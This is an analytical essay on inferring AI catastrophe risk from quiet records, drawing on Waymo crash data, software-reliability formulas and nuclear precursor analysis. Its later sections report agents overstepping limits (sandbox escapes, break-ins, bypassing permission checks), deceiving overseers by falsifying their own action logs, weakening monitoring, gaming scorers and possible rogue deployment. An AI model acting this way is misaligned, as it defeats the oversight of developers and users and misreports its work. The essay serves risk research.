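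Waymo did that analysis itself, but outsiders have checked much of it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by an American road-safety institute that found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over about 50 million miles driven up to 2024. Journalists can also check individual crashes, as a reporter did for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which covers 78 crashes over seven months that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

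Waymo's record supports almost no conclusion about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its total mileage would have produced about three deaths, so even with no deaths it would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles by January, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

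But two events are far too few for that comparison. At the human rate, 127 million miles should produce about 1.6 deaths, and the chance of two or more is nearly 50%. A 95% interval for Waymo's true rate runs from about 0.15 to 4.6 times the human one, so Waymo could be much safer than people on this measure or much more dangerous.

Deciding which deaths to count can also be hard. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo ignores fault in its published comparisons, for both human drivers and its own cars, which avoids arguments about blame. But with only a handful of deaths, including or excluding one such case would noticeably change the rate.

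Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. It groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries, and reports 95% fewer crashes in the combined category. Most of these crashes are not fatal, so the figure does not establish a 95% reduction in deaths. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, estimates that a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

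Zipper's headline contradicts The Argument's, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, but much of the disagreement disappears when deaths and injuries are considered separately. Zipper is right about deaths. On injuries, one of his sources complained in January that he had seen no unbiased analysis, and the IIHS study came out six months later.

### Why cars suit the method

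Three conditions make this kind of counting possible, and AI models meet none of them well. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so Waymo cannot simply leave out the bad ones. Police and governments have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, which provides a baseline.

Even for cars, the conditions hold only partly. According to IIHS, companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The crash figures for human drivers also need correcting, because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. The researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the companies' crash reports, in some cases because the automation had been switched off.

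A developer could publish the number of sessions its models handle, and a law could require it to report incidents. A baseline would be harder to find, because there is no average human rate of catastrophes per conversation. Nor can anyone observe how much harm people would do without a model, which is also why uplift is hard to estimate.

Waymo's record also applies only to the conditions in which the company compiled it. The crash comparison covers surface streets, because the company has driven too few miles on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after problems in construction zones. The order doesn't contradict the figures for city streets, which could not have ruled out the problems on freeways.

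### Software too reliable to test

Engineers faced the same difficulty long before driverless cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as the one for critical systems in civil aircraft, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

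They asked what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that the probability of its running for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 50% confident that a program will work for a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it work without failure for that long, about 114,000 years.

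Applied to AI, the formula gives an 80% chance (4 ÷ 5) that four years without a catastrophe will be followed by a fifth. This gives an idea of how little confidence those years justify by themselves. It doesn't mean that next year's risk is 20%, because we know more about AI models than how long they have been in use. But a developer that puts the risk far below 20% must get nearly all of its confidence from its tests, its safeguards and its understanding of the model.

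Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about software. An engineer who needs a program to run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, has to believe before the test begins that it will run that long. In December 2025, a researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* made a related criticism of Kalra and Paddock, arguing that nobody builds a driverless car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The researcher's own work on this question still found that strong claims were hard to prove and that the final confidence depended heavily on the initial level.

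In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of their first paper still held two decades later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit on what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so better evidence can change that limit.

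Meanwhile, some requirements had become even harder to meet. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a protection system that would fail at most once in ten million demands. For a proposed newer reactor, the limit was once in a billion.

### Calculated and observed nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers cannot learn how often accidents happen by waiting for them. Instead, they estimate how often pumps, valves, power supplies and operators fail, then combine these figures to calculate the yearly chance that a reactor's core will overheat and be damaged. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

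The world's power reactors have since passed 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They destroyed or melted the cores of five reactors, because three melted at Fukushima. How badly this record fits the calculation depends on how one counts:

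| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | about 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents in the United States, over roughly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | about 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Critics can use the second row to argue that the industry's calculations were far too optimistic. They can raise the count by including partial melts at early or experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. But the 0.4% figure is correct only if the five reactors failed independently, and one tsunami caused three of the failures.

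Defenders can answer that the American study never covered a Soviet design like Chernobyl's, and that the American record alone is consistent with the study. They can add that operators improved their plants after each accident, so an average over the whole history overstates today's danger. This is plausible, but the accidents also exposed causes that calculations had missed or underrated. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at once. Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators gives a very small probability of losing them all, but that probability is wrong if the same wave can reach every generator.

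The record is too short to settle the argument or the claims about newer reactors. If a designer calculates one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, confirming that rate by the rule of three would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt. With about 440 reactors running worldwide, that would take nearly 700 years.

AI developers are in a weaker position than the nuclear industry was in 1975 because they have no comparable figures for the parts of their safety arguments, such as the chance that a monitor misses an act of sabotage. They therefore have no calculated rate to check against the record.

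### Why AI is harder

A power reactor runs for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic alone introduced at least four between April and November 2026. Zipper quotes Koopman's suggestion that driverless-car companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because an update could make the cars more dangerous overnight. If AI developers did this, a model would have only a quarter of a model-year on its record after three months, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the rate is higher than that, so such a short record would not rule out any estimate that people hold.

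The alternative is to pool the records of successive models, as Waymo pools its software versions, but that makes sense only if the versions are alike. After Anthropic privately described how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and its immediate successor, Opus 4.6, METR thought the changes might well be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. METR's own tests also suggested a difference. It found five cases of cheating by Opus 4.5 in one set of tasks and 19 by Opus 4.6, although it had not run or checked the two sets of tests identically.

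Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula for this situation. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh has an 11/12 chance of being safe and about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They considered even this optimistic, because it treats the next product as similar to the earlier ones. A more capable model may be able to do things that no earlier model could attempt, and years without a catastrophe from weaker models are no evidence about those things. If only the last six months of use involved models capable of causing a catastrophe, only five of the 40 model-years in the earlier example count, and the exact upper limit rises to about 45%.

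Failures of AI models can also be correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A flaw in one copy is in all of them, and a single trigger could set off many at once. A billion sessions without an incident, spread over 20 versions of a model, provide a billion trials of whether an ordinary session goes wrong but only 20 of whether a version contains a hidden flaw. With no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a version contains such a flaw is about 14%.

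Adding a second model as a monitor helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote different programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews, partly so that a single system's blind spot would matter less. The advice is sound, but multiplying the monitors' failure rates would wrongly treat their failures as unrelated.

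Unlike road hazards, people who try to misuse a model look for weaknesses in its safeguards and share what they find. The chance of a successful attack can therefore stay close to zero for a year and then jump on the day somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak. The lack of incidents during that year would be accurate evidence of the risk at the time, but not of the risk after the jailbreak.

### What a quiet record can exclude

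The record still provides some evidence about the risk. Suppose that in late 2022 someone gave a 20% probability to the view that public use of AI carried a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, and an 80% probability to the view that the chance was 1%. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 6% under the first view and 96% under the second. That person should now give the first view a probability of less than 2%.

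Heavy use also quickly reveals many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across a million copies of a model running at once, such a fault would cause an error about every two days. Faults that ordinary use can trigger are therefore unlikely to stay hidden for long, but those that need an unusual opportunity may.

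The absence of a catastrophe may be most informative about claims that misuse is easy. If a widely available model gave any malicious novice a 1% chance of killing thousands of people, and 1,000 such novices had seriously tried, the chance that all of them would have failed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The absence of a catastrophe would then be strong evidence against such a claim about the chatbots of 2023. But if only ten people had tried, the chance that all ten would have failed is about 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of serious attempts, and developers see only some of those.

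The absence of a catastrophe is weakest as evidence against a growing risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1% in the first year and then doubled each year, to 2%, 4% and 8%. The probability of four years without a catastrophe would be about 86%, compared with 96% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so four such years barely favor the constant risk over the growing one. Yet the risk in the fifth year would be 16% if the doubling continued, rather than 1%.

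## Can near misses stand in for catastrophes that have not happened?

Nuclear regulators have had too few meltdowns to measure the risk of one, so they also study smaller failures. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected reports of such failures at power plants and estimated how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage. This method is attractive for AI because developers in 2026 had many smaller failures to study but no catastrophes. However, it requires some idea of how a smaller failure would become a disaster, and for AI much of that is still guesswork.

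### The Browns Ferry fire

In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check a wall seal for air leaks and started a fire. The fire damaged so many cables that one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems. Operators shut the reactor down and cooled it with other pumps, and the core survived.

The NRC calls such an event a precursor. Its analysts start with the kind of model engineers use to calculate accident rates. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the chance that core damage would follow. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts this chance at about 40% for the Browns Ferry fire. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains this figure as the chance of core damage if another fire disabled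 the same amount of equipment.

A precursor can also be a hidden fault. If a backup generator was unable to start for three months but was never needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those months. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage calculated for it is at least one in a million. A precursor is classed as "important" if that probability is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

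To estimate the risk across the industry, the NRC adds up these probabilities for a year and divides by the number of reactor-years. Suppose that 100 reactors run for a year and have nine events at one in 100,000 and one event at one in 1,000. The result is

(9 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 92,000 per reactor-year. The single serious event supplies more than 90% of it. Real data are similarly lopsided. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of near misses is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

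### Did precursors expose an understated risk?

The first results appeared in 1982 and seemed to show that the official risk estimate was much too low. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. This was 46 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which had calculated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, though severe core damage and core melt are somewhat different categories.

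The industry's safety body, INPO, replied that the new figure was 30 times too high, according to correspondence held by the NRC (1983). INPO gave plants credit for the repairs they were making after Three Mile Island and other accidents, and objected that the NRC's simplified models did not match the plants' equipment. But INPO also counted reactor-years into 1982 without counting the precursors from those extra years, which made the rate look lower than it was.

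At a rate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, American reactors should have had 11 or 12 cases in their roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation, but the country has had one major accident. Plants changed a good deal after Three Mile Island, so this later record does not settle how dangerous they were in the 1970s. Experts had reached estimates that differed by a factor of 30, despite working from largely the same events.

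The NRC has since stopped using the sum to check predicted accident rates. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says such comparisons were "deemed by many to be inappropriate". One difficulty is that the probability attached to each precursor comes from the same kind of model as the prediction, so if those models leave out a path to disaster, both numbers will be too low.

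Precursors can still reveal what a risk model leaves out. Sattison notes that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event anywhere in their risk model, the model may be inadequate. This check does not require probabilities, so it is easy to apply to AI. For example, the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was an event that the company's February argument did not cover.

### An invented year at an AI developer

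Suppose a developer thoroughly searches a year's transcripts and finds 522 cases in which an agent acted out of bounds. For each kind of act, analysts estimate the chance that live monitoring would miss it, the chance that a missed act would reach a critical system (such as the one that trains the next model), and the chance that a catastrophe would then follow. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of act | Number | Goes unnoticed | Reaches a critical system | Catastrophe follows | Contribution to yearly risk |
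|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works around a permission check | 500 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Leaves its sandbox | 20 | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.0004 |
| Breaks into another organisation | 2 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.0010 |

The contributions add up to 0.0019, or about one in 530 per year, and the two break-ins supply more than half of it.

The estimate depends heavily on the guess about how often a catastrophe would follow once a case reaches a critical system. If the guess is 10%, the yearly risk is about one in 53. If it is 0.1%, the risk is about one in 5,300. Neither guess is obviously unreasonable, so the same evidence can produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100. By comparison, missing half of the incidents would only halve the estimate. The multiplication may also understate the risk, because a model that can evade monitoring may be better than average at reaching critical systems.

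Nuclear analysts have better data for their guesses. Sattison describes how they derived a safety function's failure rate from how many times it had failed and how many times a test or real event had required it. A developer could do something similar for part of the table by planting incidents to see how many its monitors miss, and by having testers start from a sandbox escape to see how far they get, but nobody can run a trial of the last step.

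A regulator could leave out the last step. The table then gives the expected number of unnoticed acts that reach a critical system, which is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.19 per year, or roughly a one in six chance of at least one in a year. The regulator could fairly use this figure to test a developer's claim that its monitoring makes such an event very unlikely, though the figure does not estimate the risk of catastrophe.

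### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a list of precursors for AI agents. It contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for an assessment it carried out in February and March 2026, and adds new ones as it finds them. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models' capabilities, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

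METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, the agent resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier.

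In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That offers limited reassurance, because the list could only include cases that someone caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

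The 44 cases do not include the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, and including them would probably change what the cases show. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the attack on Hugging Face falsified parts of the record of their own actions in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that investigators examined. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, and they did not see agents succeed in altering the original records afterwards. But the agents were attempting something that no agent on METR's list had managed.

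The list has no denominator, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Of its 44 incidents, 25 (57%) involve both overreach and deception, but that share cannot be generalised to all incidents, because METR chose its own 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. The list includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may publish more detail, so the difference does not show that Claude behaves worse. One confirmed case is still enough to refute a claim that agents never conceal what they do, and a safety analyst can use the list to find out which steps towards a serious loss of control have already happened.

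Researchers have measured how often some milder misconduct occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real transcripts of programming agents, reports that 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. At that rate, 19,000 of every million sessions would contain such a case. An analyst could put this number in the first column of a precursor table, but would still have to estimate how often such an act leads to anything worse.

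### How close did the Hugging Face attack come?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, gave one of the most alarming interpretations of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far towards takeover she felt the attack had gone, not the chance of takeover. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas in this attack more than 1,000 agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together on ambitious projects.

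In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said, "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be capable of a rogue deployment, in which they keep running covertly inside the company that built them. She thinks they could plausibly then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its AI development, by which time governments might depend on those systems.

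Others think the agents were doing roughly what the test asked, but in the wrong place. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, points out that the exercise told the model to attack a server and run commands on it, which is "about as adversarial as instructions get". According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the agent escaped because it pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively. A reader of Cotra's post similarly suggested in a comment that perhaps "the system is trying very hard to complete the task".

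The investigation produced evidence for both readings. Greenblatt reports that agents most commonly joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This fits narrow task-seeking. But Cotra describes agents that risked failing their own tasks, and sometimes ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do that. OpenAI says agents had also been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so one badly configured test cannot explain everything. The investigators worked almost entirely with data from July 7 to 13 and could not examine how far the security breach extended.

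Misconfiguration also played a part in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where some prompts were faulty, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Yet in some runs, agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The article concludes that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", so it is less reassuring to learn that an agent was only pursuing its task. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

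In terms of precursor analysis, the two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about how likely it is that agents able to work together against a scorer would turn those abilities against their human supervisors. If one reader puts that chance at one in ten and another at one in 10,000, the same attack counts a thousand times more for the first reader. Ranking incidents would not resolve this disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses warning levels that run up to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control, but analysts would also need to know how often an event at one level leads to the next.

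Experiments could narrow the disagreement by testing whether agents keep hiding their actions after their scores are final. If they do, narrow task-seeking would be a poor explanation, because hiding could no longer improve their scores. Cotra's forecast also has a date, so it can be checked, although a successful rogue deployment would be hard to observe.

### When near misses are informative

Near misses are most informative about a catastrophe when people understand how one could lead to the other. Engineers know fairly well how a loss of power can damage a reactor core. Sattison argues that an industry's risk models must be mature enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the possible accident sequences. AI developers can describe some routes from a sandbox escape to a disaster, but they have no comparable grounds for thinking they have found them all.

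Consistent recording matters just as much. American nuclear plants must report certain events by law, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each site, so Sattison considered compliance "virtually absolute". But he still warned against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection criteria and models kept changing. AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for incidents and what to publish.

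The near miss and the catastrophe must also share a mechanism. A generator that fails in a monthly test is the same machine that would fail in a blackout, but an agent that breaks a rule to finish a programming task may or may not share a mechanism with one that plans to seize control of a company.

Claims about reckless agents come closest to meeting these conditions. A developer can record every run inside the company, and the same willingness to ignore a limit could cause trivial or serious damage depending on what the agent can access. Claims about patient sabotage are much further from meeting them, because a model that was waiting for a good opportunity would avoid small violations.

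Failed attempts to make biological weapons may rarely come to light. Someone who fails to grow a pathogen at home has no reason to tell anyone, and investigators may never learn that the person asked a model for help. Developers can count blocked requests, but many come from students, scientists and the company's own testers. A small number of known plots could therefore mean either that the risk is low or that many attempts stay hidden.

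The NRC's treatment of hidden faults offers a partial way around this, because an analyst can assess a broken safeguard without waiting for an attack. Take the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, when about 50,000 people had access to the contractors' platforms. Suppose that one in 100,000 such people would seriously try to build a weapon, and that unfiltered help would turn one attempt in 1,000 into a mass-casualty attack that would otherwise have failed. The added risk would be

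50,000 × 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. Both rates are invented, and changing either one tenfold would move the answer to one in 200 or one in 20,000. Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse, just as a plant may never have needed its broken generator, but the gap still added risk while it lasted.

NRC analysts also check whether two protections were out of service at the same time. The fault that disabled Anthropic's classifiers also switched off the logging, so the analysts would have found such an overlap here. It is also not unusual for a fault to go unnoticed for months. Of the 99 precursors involving degraded equipment that the NRC identified from 2007 to 2016, 28 had existed for at least a decade, including 13 that had existed since the plant was built.

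For biological weapons, counting safeguard failures is probably more useful than counting failed attacks. A developer can record how long a filter was off and how many people could have used the model during that time. It would still need other evidence, such as controlled trials, to estimate how much the model would have helped them.
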